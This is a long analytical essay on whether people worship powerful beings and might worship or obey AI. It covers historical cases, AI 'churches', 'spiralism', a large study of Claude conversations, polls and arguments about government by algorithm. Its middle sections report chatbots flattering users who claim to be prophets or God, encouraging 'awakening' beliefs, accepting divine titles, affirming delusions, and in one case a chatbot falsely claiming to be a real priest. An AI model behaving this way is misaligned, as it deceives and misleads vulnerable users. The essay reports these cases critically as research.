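The British explorer James Cook landed at Kealakekua Bay, on the island of Hawaii, in January 1779, during the Makahiki, a festival that marked the yearly return of the god Lono. Priests took Cook to a temple, wrapped him in red cloth and performed a ceremony. After that, when he came ashore, a priest walked ahead of him announcing Lono, and the common people lay face down. He left as the festival ended but, according to Times Higher Education, storm damage to a mast forced him back a few days later, at the wrong time in the ritual calendar. He tried to take the king hostage over a stolen boat, and Hawaiians killed him.

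In *Captain Cook at Hawaii* (1989) and other works, the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that the Hawaiians had received Cook as a manifestation of the god Lono. The Sri Lankan anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere replied in 1992 that Europeans had invented the story. Explorers had claimed for centuries that the people they met worshipped them, often without understanding their language. Obeyesekere thought the Hawaiians had made Cook a chief with the name Lono, probably because their king wanted Cook's help in a war against the island of Maui.

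Borofsky (1997), in *Cook, Lono, Obeyesekere, and Sahlins*, checked both arguments against the records of the voyage and found Obeyesekere careless with his sources. He also noted that the British never reported anyone taking Cook for a god elsewhere in Polynesia, which would be odd if they had brought the myth with them. Obeyesekere answered that only Hawaiians had lain down before Cook and called him Lono, so the British had something to misread only there. Obeyesekere's theory about Maui is weaker. Valeri (1994) found no evidence that the king asked for Cook's help, and thought the other officers would have recorded such a request. But the Hawaiian artist and writer Herb Kawainui Kane, replying to Borofsky, noted that Pacific chiefs often proposed joint wars to European captains.

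Kane and Valeri both thought the question "god or chief?" relied on a foreign idea of what a god is. The Hawaiian word *akua* meant a being of immense power, either a spirit or a living person. A high chief could share in Lono's nature and still get hungry, lose his temper and die. Hawaiians also made fun of their gods, so mocking Cook or even killing him didn't prove they thought he was an ordinary man.

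The Hawaiians probably disagreed among themselves about Cook. The priests of Lono fed the British without asking for payment and later returned part of Cook's body to his crew. The warrior chiefs looked after their own interests and did not prostrate themselves before him. Borofsky argues that the priests had the authority to say who Lono was, and that they probably had the most power during the festival. Valeri suggests that the priests made up the temple ceremony for the occasion, combining rites for two gods, to hold a possibly dangerous visitor to a peaceful role.

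Some Hawaiians probably saw Cook as a form of Lono, but the date of his arrival and the priests' interests explain this better than awe at his ships and guns. According to Kane, a local chief called Omeeah also held the title of Lono, and commoners lay down for him in the same way, though he had no such ships or guns.

### Cortés and the returning god

In the best-known story of this kind, the Aztec ruler Moctezuma mistook the Spanish conqueror Hernán Cortés for Quetzalcoatl, a god who had promised to return from the east in 1519. Townsend (2003) argues in *Burying the White Gods* that people put this story together after the conquest. Cortés never wrote that anyone had taken him for a god. In 1552, his former chaplain, who had never crossed the Atlantic, printed the claim that Mexicans had called the Spaniards gods. The full tale of Quetzalcoatl's return first appears in the Florentine Codex,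 which the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with Aztec students and was still editing in the 1560s.

The tale suited both sides. Sahagún's students came from the families of priests and nobles who had failed to foresee the invasion, and it was kinder to say that their elders had read the omens correctly and been paralysed by them. For the Spaniards, the tale made it seem that the Aztecs had welcomed them. Globeistan's *Fifth Sun by Camilla Townsend review* quotes Townsend's later remark that in this version "the white men had nothing to feel remorse about".

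Other details also fit the story badly. Cholula, the one city where Quetzalcoatl was a leading god, was also the only one to mount a concerted attack on Cortés on his way to the capital. According to the same codex, Moctezuma's people had already taken an earlier Spanish captain for Quetzalcoatl in 1518, which undermines the claim that Cortés was taken for the god because of the year he arrived.

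The Aztecs seem to have called the Spaniards *teotl*, a word the Spaniards translated as "god". Townsend thinks it could also mean a powerful and unpredictable being, or a person who played a god in a ceremony. Cortés once took advantage of the word by sending some local allies an old musketeer, lame, scarred and blind in one eye, who fired into the air as he walked through the forest. The allies told other towns that they were bringing a *teotl* to kill Aztecs. They presumably thought the old man was dangerous rather than glorious.

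Townsend also describes how the Aztecs responded to Spanish technology, which is the evidence most relevant to machines. Moctezuma had artists record the number of men, horses and ships, and his messengers watched the Spaniards in every town. His warriors later used captured lances, made extra-long spears to use against horsemen, and learned to zigzag their canoes so that gunners couldn't aim at them. When they captured a cannon they couldn't use, they sank it in the lake so that the Spaniards couldn't use it either. They remembered how a Spanish catapult had dropped its stone nowhere near them, and how its builders had stood around jabbing fingers in one another's faces. The Aztecs knew very well that the Spaniards had better weapons, but they responded by studying the weapons, trying to counter them and finally surrendering, rather than with worship.

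The story that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods needs better support than texts written a generation later by people with their own motives. We can't rule out that some people believed it at first, because no Aztec account survives from roughly the first 20 years after the conquest. Cortés might also have hesitated to tell a Catholic king that he had let people worship him.

### Prince Philip and the pig

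Villagers on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu, thought of Prince Philip, the husband of Queen Elizabeth II, as a brother. They believed he was the son of a mountain spirit and had somehow found his way to Europe and married a queen. Stories about two brothers, one of whom leaves home, are common in that part of the Pacific. When Philip died in 2021, many obituaries reported that the villagers worshipped him as a god. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Prince Philip Timeline*, which draws on ethnographic work on the island, calls this a journalistic exaggeration.

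The relationship began in 1966, when people in the village of Iounhanen gave a pig to the senior British official in the islands, who died before repaying them. In 1978 one of his successors heard about the pig and returned with a signed photograph of Prince Philip and five clay pipes. A villager named Tuk Nauau then carved a club for killing pigs. Philip posed with it, and the palace sent the villagers the photograph.

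Both the British and the villagers had practical reasons to maintain the link with Philip. Britain and France ruled the islands together and were about to leave, and each wanted a friendly government to take over. The French were courting a larger religious movement on Tanna, so the British had reason to befriend the villages that claimed Philip. Those villages were poor, remote and little respected by their neighbours, and their link with a prince brought them fame and tourists. It also led to a quarrel between Iounhanen and nearby Iakel, which took much of the tourist trade.

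The movement had little ritual. Jack Naiva, who started it with Nauau, told a visitor that they had no songs or special house for Philip. British officials heard that Philip would come home one day and make old men young again. The villagers may therefore have credited him with unusual powers, though the officials may have garbled what they heard. Hamilton (2021), in *Myth-busting the west's coverage of Tanna's Prince Philip movement*, argues that the islanders had taken over a piece of British culture to assert their own *mana*, or spiritual power and prestige, rather than bowing to their former rulers.

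### Sacrifices to the emperor

People certainly worshipped Roman emperors, in the sense that they built them temples, appointed priests and made sacrifices. In 29 BC Octavian, later the emperor Augustus, let Greeks in what is now Turkey set up sacred precincts to him. He had just defeated Mark Antony, who had controlled the region.

The historian Simon Price, in *Rituals and Power* (1984), tried to explain why Greek cities in Asia Minor treated the Roman emperor like a god. He thought earlier historians had dismissed the cult as political flattery because Christianity had taught them to separate religion from politics. On his reading, the cult helped the cities make sense of their subjection to an outside power. They already had temples, festivals and sacrifices for beings far stronger than any citizen, who might help or ruin them. A distant emperor resembled these beings more than he resembled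 a local magistrate.

The honours were also part of a negotiation. In AD 41, envoys from Alexandria, in Egypt, brought the emperor Claudius a list of honours and a list of requests. He accepted some statues but refused a temple and a high priest. He confirmed several of the city's privileges and put off its request for a council.

*Emperor Worship and Roman Religion* (2003), a review of Ittai Gradel's book of the same name, describes a similar approach to emperor worship in Italy. Gradel treats worship as a way of honouring someone with absolute power, neither purely religious nor purely political. In his account, divine honours were the highest on a scale that also included statues and titles, and whether the emperor was really a god was a question for philosophers.

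Price doubted that "belief" was the right word for this, since it suggests a creed to accept or reject. Around AD 112 the Roman governor Pliny tested people accused of being Christians by having them call on the gods, offer wine and incense to the emperor's image, and curse Christ. He released those who did, apparently without asking what they thought the emperor was.

People's private behavior may be a better guide to what they think. The classicist Arthur Darby Nock pointed out that people who had recovered from an illness left thank-offerings to gods but not to rulers, and later scholars have found only a few possible exceptions. Anna does almost the reverse with her chatbot, since she brings it her private troubles at night but would feel silly burning incense to it.

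### Praise that keeps growing

Modern personality cults have not needed temples. The political scientist Xavier Márquez calls the escalating praise of a leader "flattery inflation", as Victoria University of Wellington's *Cult of personality* explains. Officials praise the leader because they want promotion or fear dismissal. Once everyone calls him wise, doing so no longer proves loyalty, so an ambitious official calls him a genius and the rest have to keep up. Inside Story gives the example of the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, who came to be called "the Giant of the Carpathians" and "the Source of Our Light".

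Absurd praise can be more useful to a dictator than sensible praise. Isegoria's *A Simple Model of Cults of Personality* presents it as a signal of commitment, since people who are willing to praise him more extravagantly are probably more loyal. The dictator learns roughly how much support he has, but ordinary people don't, because they can't safely discuss it with each other. This works only if he treats the praise as a signal and doesn't start to believe it.

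Career incentives can do great harm even when nobody believes the compliments. James Kung and Shuo Chen studied Chinese provincial leaders during the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward. They found that leaders with a realistic chance of promotion took more grain from their provinces than those who had risen as far as they were likely to go, and that ambition explained the difference better than ideology.

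Márquez has also contrasted the view of leader cults as propaganda with the view of them as ritual. People who march and chant together may feel real excitement and associate it with the leader on the banners, even if no speech has persuaded them of anything. So a cult can produce sincere feelings as well as insincere praise, and an observer in the crowd would have trouble telling them apart.

The economist Timur Kuran's name for the false part is preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition, which is choosing to express a preference in public that differs from one's private preference. It can make a ruler look secure until shortly before he falls. In an invented example, ten officials all despise their leader, but each will stop applauding only after a certain number of others have stopped:

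| Official | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others who must stop first (Monday) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Others who must stop first (Tuesday) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

On Monday the first official stops applauding and nobody joins him. On Tuesday the second official is slightly braver, so he stops too. That is enough for the third, and soon nobody is applauding, though their opinion of the leader hasn't changed. The philosopher Lomasky finds Kuran's analysis of the abrupt collapse of Communist regimes in Eastern Europe especially illuminating. On 21 December 1989 part of a crowd in Bucharest began to jeer during a speech by Ceaușescu. He fled the next day, and soldiers shot him on Christmas Day.

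The French writer Étienne de La Boétie recognised part of this around 1550, in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. He argued that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him, and would fall if they stopped serving him. He thought they keep serving out of habit, and because a handful of favourites profit from the tyrant's rule, hundreds profit from the favourites, and thousands from the hundreds. He also noticed that kings used religious trappings and kept out of sight to seem more than human.

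But it is misleading to say that the subjects "consent". In the Monday example, nobody wants the leader, and anyone who stops applauding while the others continue will probably be punished. La Boétie was right that the subjects could free themselves by acting together, but Kuran explains why they may fail to.

### Would a machine get the same treatment?

These cases suggest that people often treat someone as a god because it is useful to them, or are later said to have done so because the story is useful to others. So reverence for machines is partly a question about institutions. Suppose Anna's employer buys an AI system to plan the company's work, and the director who chose it promotes people who admire it. Anna thinks the system is fairly good, but she calls it brilliant in a meeting because her colleague has just called it excellent. By spring, someone is thanking it in a speech. Perhaps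 nobody in the office reveres the system, but a new employee would think from what people say that they all do.

If ability inspires worship, the best machines should attract the most reverence, whoever is watching. If incentives matter more, employees could show plenty of reverence for a mediocre machine when their company rewards them for it, and much of that reverence would disappear in an anonymous survey. Researchers could test this by asking employees the same questions with and without their names attached.

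Reports of machine worship also deserve the scrutiny that Townsend gave the story of Cortés. A company may like people to hear that its product inspires awe, and its critics may like a story about gullible users. Journalists kept repeating the story of Prince Philip's divinity because they enjoyed it. It helps to know whether the supposed worshippers call themselves worshippers and what they actually do.

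Someone who still thinks that people worship the powerful could point to the hymn with which Athenians greeted the Macedonian king Demetrius the Besieger around 290 BC. Valeri quotes it at the start of his review. The Athenians sang that the other gods were deaf, indifferent or absent, but "You are here, and visible to us". This sounds like worship of a man because he could do things that the gods apparently couldn't. Flatterers also need a reason to call someone a god rather than choose some other compliment, and the likeliest reason is that great power already reminds people of gods. None of the strangers or rulers in these stories was superhuman, either. The Aztecs could see Spaniards bleed and catapults fail, whereas a machine that was nearly always right would give people far fewer reasons to doubt it.

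This good reply probably shows that power makes worship easier, but it doesn't show that power is enough. Historians remember the conquerors whom people deified, but most generals, governors and moneylenders have had enormous power over somebody without being worshipped. The Athenians' devotion followed events closely. They honoured Demetrius as a saviour god in 307 BC, after he freed the city, then refused to let him in six years later, when he had lost a great battle. By the time of the hymn he controlled Athens again, and the singers went on to ask him for peace and for help against a hostile neighbour. The Athenians revolted against him a few years later.

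Of these cases, the hymn is still the closest to Anna's. The Athenians praised Demetrius for being present and able to help, and she values her chatbot for much the same reasons. If she ever came to revere it, she would probably do so gradually, after it had answered hundreds of her requests, and not because its intelligence astonished her on the first day.

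## Who has treated AI as a god or a guru so far?

A few small organisations have promised to worship or build an AI god, and some people have privately addressed a chatbot as a god. The organisations attract most press coverage, but the god they describe is usually a machine that does not exist yet. The best evidence about private devotion comes from a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. About 1 in 3,900 contained the strongest kind of submission the researchers looked for, and only some of that submission was religious.

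### Churches for a future machine

Anthony Levandowski founded Way of the Future, a church, in California in 2015. Two years later he told *Wired* that there was little else to call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human but a god. He also hoped that such a machine would treat people as its beloved elders. Worship would be partly a precaution, since people who showed respect early might get better treatment later. The Athenians who sang to Demetrius had a similar motive.

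The church seems to have done very little. Levandowski closed it in 2021 and gave its funds, about $170,000, to a civil-rights organisation. That sum had not changed since 2017, which suggests that the church received and spent little money. He reopened it in 2023 and claimed that "a couple thousand people" wanted a spiritual connection with AI through it. The figure is his own, and wanting a connection takes less commitment than joining a church.

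Theta Noir began in 2020 as an art collective making an album. It later added symbols, poetry and live rituals devoted to MENA, a hypothetical AI that is supposed to become a kind, all-powerful ruler and end inequality. In 2023 it launched an online game in which players deciphered hidden messages in an operating manual. Its website describes the project as performance art that creates "speculative counter-myths", but Beth Singler, the anthropologist who collected the "blessed by the algorithm" tweets, classifies it as a new religious movement. Both descriptions could be right, because people can perform a ritual as art and come to believe in it. There is no reliable count of the participants or of those who believe in MENA.

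Singler also describes the Turing Church, a movement of people who want to use technology to go beyond human limits. Giulio Prisco, one of its founders, writes openly of wanting to "hack religion" and expects people to find gods among the stars, build gods, become gods and resurrect the dead. Other futurists dislike this kind of talk. In 2002 Mitchell Howe discussed an imagined AI that would run the world much as a system operator runs a computer network. He thought it was a poor match for God because it would not want worship and would take orders from mortals.

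The AI god these churches expect doesn't exist yet, so unlike a chatbot, it can't give wrong answers. But it also can't give useful answers or comfort anyone, which may be why the churches have stayed small while hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots.

### Spiralism

In September 2025 Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI* on the forum LessWrong. She had noticed a pattern in Reddit posts, mostly by users of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. After long conversations, the chatbot would take on a new personality and say it had awakened. The user and the chatbot would then describe themselves as a pair with a shared mission. The user would post the chatbot's manifestos online, along with prompts meant to awaken the same personality in other people's chatbots. Spirals and recursion came up often in the writing, so Lopez called the beliefs "spiralism".

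She called these personalities parasitic because they seemed to spread while harming their users. A personality could spread this way without intending to, as a chain letter does. Spiralism has no known leader, membership list or agreed creed, though some press reports called it a cult. Nobody has counted its followers, and journalists have interviewed only a few. The number of posts is a poor guide to the number of followers, because one person can run several accounts and a chatbot can write a manifesto in seconds.

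Sharma and colleagues found a similar group of conversations in the Claude data, in which users believed they were awakening the AI and called themselves "Keeper" or "Memory Guardian". Claude often encouraged them. In one example, it told the user that nothing more beautiful could happen to "fragments like us". This makes it less likely that what Lopez described is limited to one product.

The mysticism may come partly from the models. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that two copies of Claude, left to talk to each other without a task, tended to drift towards gratitude, cosmic unity and spiritual bliss. A user who encounters this kind of language could easily take it for a revelation.

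However, someone who thinks he has awakened a machine isn't necessarily worshipping it. He may see himself as its saviour or father. In other conversations, people told Claude that they themselves were prophets, divine beings or God, and Claude sometimes replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". In those replies Claude was flattering users, which is the opposite of ruling them.

### How much of it is a joke?

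Religious talk about algorithms is often playful. Of the 181 tweets Singler collected, by her count only 26 contained a specifically religious element, such as an altar or praying hands. Most of the others celebrated a video that had done well, a good song recommendation or a profitable shift, or just said that the writer had been blessed. She found only seven tweets with "cursed by the algorithm" in the same five years, so people seem to have used this language mainly to celebrate good luck.

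Someone who prays that the "algorithm gods" will bless tonight's upload is probably just hoping for views. The writer who praised the Algorithm's "serene, all knowing majesty" and looked forward to rebirth as a creature of pure logic was surely writing parody. Singler did not try to count the jokes, and a tweet seldom gives enough context to identify one.

Singler also warns against dismissing parody, because jokes can give later believers a tradition to point to. She previously studied Jediism, which is named after the knights in *Star Wars*. In the 2001 census about 390,000 people in England and Wales gave their religion as Jedi, many as a prank, but some people practise it in earnest. The same could happen with AI, though Singler did not track whether any of the people who wrote the tweets became believers.

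### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer website, dated 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small model first removed those that were plainly technical, factual or malicious, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on seven scales.

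Three of the scales measure whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The other four, including authority projection, measure conditions that might make such distortion more likely. Anthropic published the rates in its summary of the study.

| Authority projection | How the user treats Claude | Example | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or a peer | Disagrees with it freely | Nearly always |
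| Mild | Occasionally as an authority on one subject | "you're the expert on this" | 1 in 175 |
| Moderate | Regularly as having better judgement | "you know better than me" | 1 in 8,500 |
| Severe | As a "sovereign or divine authority" | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | 1 in 3,900 |

The severe rate comes to about 385 conversations in the sample. At Claude's rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 26,000 severe cases daily. But other chatbots may attract different users and respond to them differently.

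The scale measures what people say about Claude's standing, not how far they follow its advice. If Anna asked Claude what to do 20 times and followed its advice every time, her conversation would score "none" unless she also said that its judgement was better than hers. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how many people defer to Claude without saying so.

They also overstate how many people see Claude as divine. The full instructions for the severe level cover parents and masters as well as gods, so a user who calls Claude "Daddy" and asks permission to go out can qualify. The instructions for rating distorted beliefs exclude role-play, but those for authority projection do not, and some of the conversations were creative role-play or sexual games of dominance. In others, the only sign of submission was a code comment such as "Problem solved, my master".

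In the table, severe cases are about twice as common as moderate ones on this scale, but rarer on the other six. This may be because a title like "Master" can put a conversation in the top category, and people use such titles in games and as figures of speech.

### Masters, mentors and goddesses

The researchers also sorted 539 conversations with moderate or severe authority projection by the role the user gave Claude. From most to least common, the roles were expert, mentor or adviser; servant, with the user as master; owner or master; spiritual or divine figure; and parent or partner. The model had misclassified the servant conversations, which should have scored "none" by the researchers' own definition.

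If each conversation had only one role, the fourth most common role could account for at most a quarter of the 539 conversations. That would be about 135, or roughly 1 in 11,000 of the whole sample. This ceiling is rough because the researchers worked from summaries of eight groups of conversations, and one group could count towards more than one role.

Severe cases are so rare that even a small error rate could distort the count. If the model wrongly rated just 1 in 10,000 conversations as severe, it would produce 150 false cases, a large share of the 385. When the researchers compared its ratings with a person's on 50 conversations, the two matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. That is reassuring about the general picture, but 50 conversations are far too few to reveal an error that happens once in 10,000. In a separate test, the first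 model wrongly threw out about 9% of the conversations that had moderate or severe signs of authority projection or any of the other three conditions.

In some of these conversations, users called Claude "goddess", "Lord", "Eternal One" and "Archangel Michael", and asked it, "may I sleep now". They accepted its guidance about their souls and their life's purpose without checking it, and some deferred to it about marriage and careers. Claude sometimes accepted the titles or claimed to have a soul. One of the names was Nyarlathotep, a god from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, which suggests that at least one person was playing. Other users kept some judgement of their own.

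This is good evidence that a few people treat a chatbot much as believers treat a god. It is weaker evidence that they sincerely worship it, because nobody interviewed the users, and a model generated the quotations to illustrate what people wrote.

### False beliefs and happy users

Conversations with more authority projection were also more likely to contain potential for distortion and to show signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief or regretted an action. Of the four conditions, authority projection and emotional attachment were most strongly linked to these signs.

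Submission may make people easier to mislead, but people who already hold strange beliefs may also be quicker to submit to a chatbot that confirms them. The same model also rated both submission and distortion from the same text, so it may have scored a conversation higher on one because the other looked alarming.

Actual harm was hard to detect. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations, and signs of a regretted action in 0.018%. Users had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships and sent messages that Claude had written for them. Some later said of the messages, "It wasn't me". The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret what they did may never tell the chatbot.

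Users often liked the risky conversations. The researchers analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80% of all the ratings were positive, and the share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions. The researchers did not report the ratings of submissive conversations separately.

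People who had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it gave below-average ratings, which is unsurprising because the researchers identified those cases partly by the regret. More worryingly, people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. They presumably didn't know the beliefs were false, so a company that relied on their ratings would miss the problem.

Potentially distorting conversations also became more common in the rated sample during that year, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating it. As the models got better at ordinary tasks, users may also have had fewer simple failures to complain about, which would make these conversations a larger share of the sample.

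### Why a rate per conversation is not a rate per person

The figure of 1 in 3,900 is a share of conversations. The researchers did not link conversations by the same user, so the study can't show what share of Claude users submit to it. At the same rate, a chatbot with 390,000 users who each have about ten conversations a week would have 3.9 million conversations in a week, about 1,000 of them severe. The rate wouldn't show how many users had those 1,000 conversations.

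| Who had the 1,000 severe conversations | People involved | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Different people, once each | 1,000 | 1 in 390 |
| People who submit in all ten of their conversations | 100 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Very heavy users, with 100 such conversations each | 10 | 1 in 39,000 |

All three fit the published rate. McArthur's guess that 1 user in 2,000 would find AI worthy of worship falls inside this range, but the range is so wide that this hardly supports him. Most of the severe conversations also probably weren't worship. The share of people who submit at least once would be larger if counted over a year instead of a week.

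In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that 0.07% of users sent such a message in a given week. That share of users is seven times the share of messages, and with 800 million weekly users it amounts to about 560,000 people.

### Cases of delusion

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have collected 43 reported cases of delusion linked to AI. Such cases can show how delusions sometimes develop over weeks or months, which a single conversation can't. They can't show how common these delusions are, because families and journalists notice breakdowns, while someone who believes his chatbot is an angel but goes to work as usual is less likely to be reported.

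Delusions linked to AI can also be about other things. Some users in the Claude data thought that spies were following them, others thought they had solved a famous problem in physics, and the chatbot agreed with them. These users may have trusted it as an expert without revering it. It is hard to know how many of them would have become ill without a chatbot, since people had delusions about radios and televisions long before chatbots existed.

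### What people tell pollsters

Far more people ask chatbots about religion than treat them as gods. In a poll that NPR and Ipsos published in September 2026, 11% of American AI users had sought spiritual guidance from AI, and 6% were currently doing so. Slightly more had used it to write prayers (13%) or study scripture (15%). NPR pointed out that Jews, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists together make up about 6% of Americans. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the poll's 6% is a share of AI users and seeking spiritual guidance from a chatbot is not the same as joining a religion.

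*AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), by the research firm Barna, reports that 48% of practising Christians in the United States would trust AI with their spiritual growth. Barna also found that 30% of all adults, and 44% of millennials, agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor. Among practising Christians, 34% agreed and 60% disagreed.

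These numbers are high, but the question only compares chatbots with pastors and doesn't measure how much people trust either. An atheist who trusts neither could agree that they are equally trustworthy. Trusting AI in principle is also different from using it. Barna found that asking about faith came near the bottom of the list of things practising Christians use AI for.

People who use AI for religion seem to want help with familiar practices. According to Gloo's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority in Americans' Lives*, about four in ten practising Christians say AI has helped them with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth. Gloo sells technology to churches, so it has an interest in such findings. It also reports that 41% of pastors use AI for Bible study. A pastor who uses a chatbot to look up a Greek verb is using it much like a dictionary.

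Americans are much less keen on AI when pollsters ask what it ought to do. Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) describes a Pew survey of about 5,000 people, 73% of whom said that AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Some people may disapprove of the practice and still seek such advice in private, but the result makes it hard to argue that most Americans are eager for religious advice from AI.

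Emotional support is probably a more common route to dependence than religion, given the Pew figures that Shipley cites. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) studied Reddit discussions to find out why people turn to chatbots for it. The attractions were mostly practical. A chatbot is always available, does not judge, lets people stay anonymous and never needs support in return. Some people also used chatbots to think about faith and the meaning of life, and one risk that emerged was that AI might replace moral or spiritual authorities. People who post on Reddit aren't typical users, but their reasons would apply to Anna, who can use her chatbot at midnight without feeling indebted to it.

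### Believers who object

Many religious people accept AI as a reference tool but object when it speaks as a priest or a god. In the Barna survey, 83% of practising Christians worried that AI would misinterpret scripture, and 72% that it would replace pastors or other spiritual leaders. Some of these Christians must also be among the 48% who would trust it with their spiritual growth.

*Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (Das, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) explored the objection in interviews with 15 Bangladeshi Hindus. Hinduism has many gods, many images of them and a long tradition of retelling their stories, which might make it seem an easy fit for AI. Several participants found chatbots useful. A 52-year-old woman who knew little scripture asked for verses that applied to stress at the office or to her family's expectations, and called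 the chatbot "kind of like a bridge". A 31-year-old man liked being able to ask religious questions without being judged.

But participants objected to AI that imitated a god's presence or claimed sacred authority, which some of them found blasphemous. They also complained that AI reduced Hinduism's many regional and philosophical traditions to a single version. Das and colleagues conclude that such systems should state their limits, present different interpretations and avoid speaking as religious authorities. The study shows that someone can welcome a machine's help with scripture and still be offended when it answers as Krishna. But its fifteen participants, some of whom the researchers found through their own social networks, can't represent a religion with around a billion followers.

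Catholics reacted similarly to Father Justin, a chatbot launched in April 2024 by the American organisation Catholic Answers. It looked like a priest, told users that it was a real one and offered to absolve them of their sins. After complaints, the organisation quickly changed the character to a lay theologian. Zheng and colleagues mention this episode and Pope Leo XIV's warning against relying on AI as an oracle among several signs of religious resistance to the technology.

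Other Christians have been more receptive. Later that year, a Catholic chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, installed an AI Jesus behind the screen of a confessional as an art project. More than 1,000 people talked to it in two months. About 230 of them gave feedback, and two-thirds of those described the conversation as a spiritual experience. Visitors who felt moved were probably more likely to give feedback. They may also have been moved by the chapel, the words of the Gospels or thoughts of Jesus, none of which requires worshipping a machine.

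## Would people let machines govern them?

Someone who would never confess his sins to an AI Jesus might still want a machine to award government contracts. He only has to think it would be more honest than the people who award them now, and he can think that without revering it.

### Decisions that citizens can't follow

The philosopher John Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for a system of government organised by computer algorithms. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he writes about ordinary offices rather than robots that seize power. Suppose a tax authority uses a program to find likely tax evaders. An official may have to approve each audit, may only be able to stop audits that the program has ordered, or may have no part in the process. Danaher counts all three as algocracy because the program shapes what people see and what they can decide.

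He expects governments to adopt such programs for good reasons, since they are fast and often more accurate than officials. His worry is about legitimacy, which a government needs if it is to have the right to make people obey its decisions. The argument is short:

1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. The more governments rely on algorithms, the less people can take part and understand.
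3. Relying on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where a program puts each item wherever there is room, so very different products end up side by side. The workers know this saves space, but they can't find anything unless the program tells them where to walk. He thinks understanding only the general purpose of a system is not enough when it can punish people. Someone accused of tax evasion should be able to examine the factors that counted against him and dispute them. That is hard if the code is a trade secret, or if the program learned its own rules from data and its programmers can't explain them.

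Making an official review each decision may not help, because the official may not be able to follow the program either. If only a few experts can, power passes to them. Danaher also considers giving every citizen an AI assistant to explain the government's algorithms. He doubts this would restore much control, and cites chess teams that paired a person with a computer. Top players could weaken these teams by overruling the computer too often.

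### Accuracy as a claim to rule

Defenders of such systems can reply that accuracy and impartiality also help make a government legitimate. A court that convicts fewer innocent people has a better claim to be obeyed, even if defendants can't follow its reasoning. Danaher partly agrees, since he thinks results matter as well as procedures and that governments would often do well to defer to an algorithm. He also discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automated decisions could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, but points out that programmers can build their own biases into the code.

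Human officials are hard to understand too. In a 2010 review, Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Ludwig Sporer found that the reasons judges gave for their sentences were a poor guide to what had influenced them. In one study of bail, judges said they had weighed many factors, but they mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation.

Mikhail Volkov argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) that secrecy and obscurity make a government illegitimate only when they lead it to violate duties it owes the public, and that algorithms don't seem to have such duties. He excuses governments too easily, because the officials who use the algorithm still have those duties. Abiri argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) that people need reasons they can understand, or a credible substitute, however accurate the system is.

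Being able to dispute a decision also affects how many mistakes go uncorrected. In this invented example, 1,000 people claim a benefit they are all entitled to.

| Who decides | Wrongly refused at first | Put right on appeal | Still without the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who give reasons | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| A program that gives none | 30 | 5 | 25 |

The program makes half as many mistakes but leaves more people without their money. Australians learned the value of appeals from Robodebt. This automated scheme spread people's annual income evenly over the year and demanded repayment of benefits if the result didn't match what they had reported. The calculation was simple enough for lawyers to find the flaw, and in 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

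However, if the program in the table wrongly refused only 10 people, it would do better than the officials even if every appeal failed. For a superhuman machine, Danaher's argument would then have to rest on respect for citizens rather than the number of mistakes. The argument from accuracy is also limited, because nobody can score a program's answer to how high a tax should be.

### Seats for an algorithm

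In January 2021 IE University, in Spain, surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States. The survey, reported in *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), asked how people would feel about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians in your country" and giving the seats to an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". In Europe, 51% were in favour, 16% strongly and 35% somewhat. Support was 66% in Spain and 75% in China, but only 31% in Britain and 40% in the United States.

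The wording probably increased support for the algorithm. It combined two proposals, so anyone who only wanted fewer politicians had to accept the algorithm too. Respondents were also told that the algorithm would serve their interests, which people doubt politicians do. The reported answers included no neutral option. Two years earlier, only a quarter of respondents had preferred AI to make important decisions about running their country, according to IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. Opinion may have shifted between the two surveys, but their questions were too different to show it.

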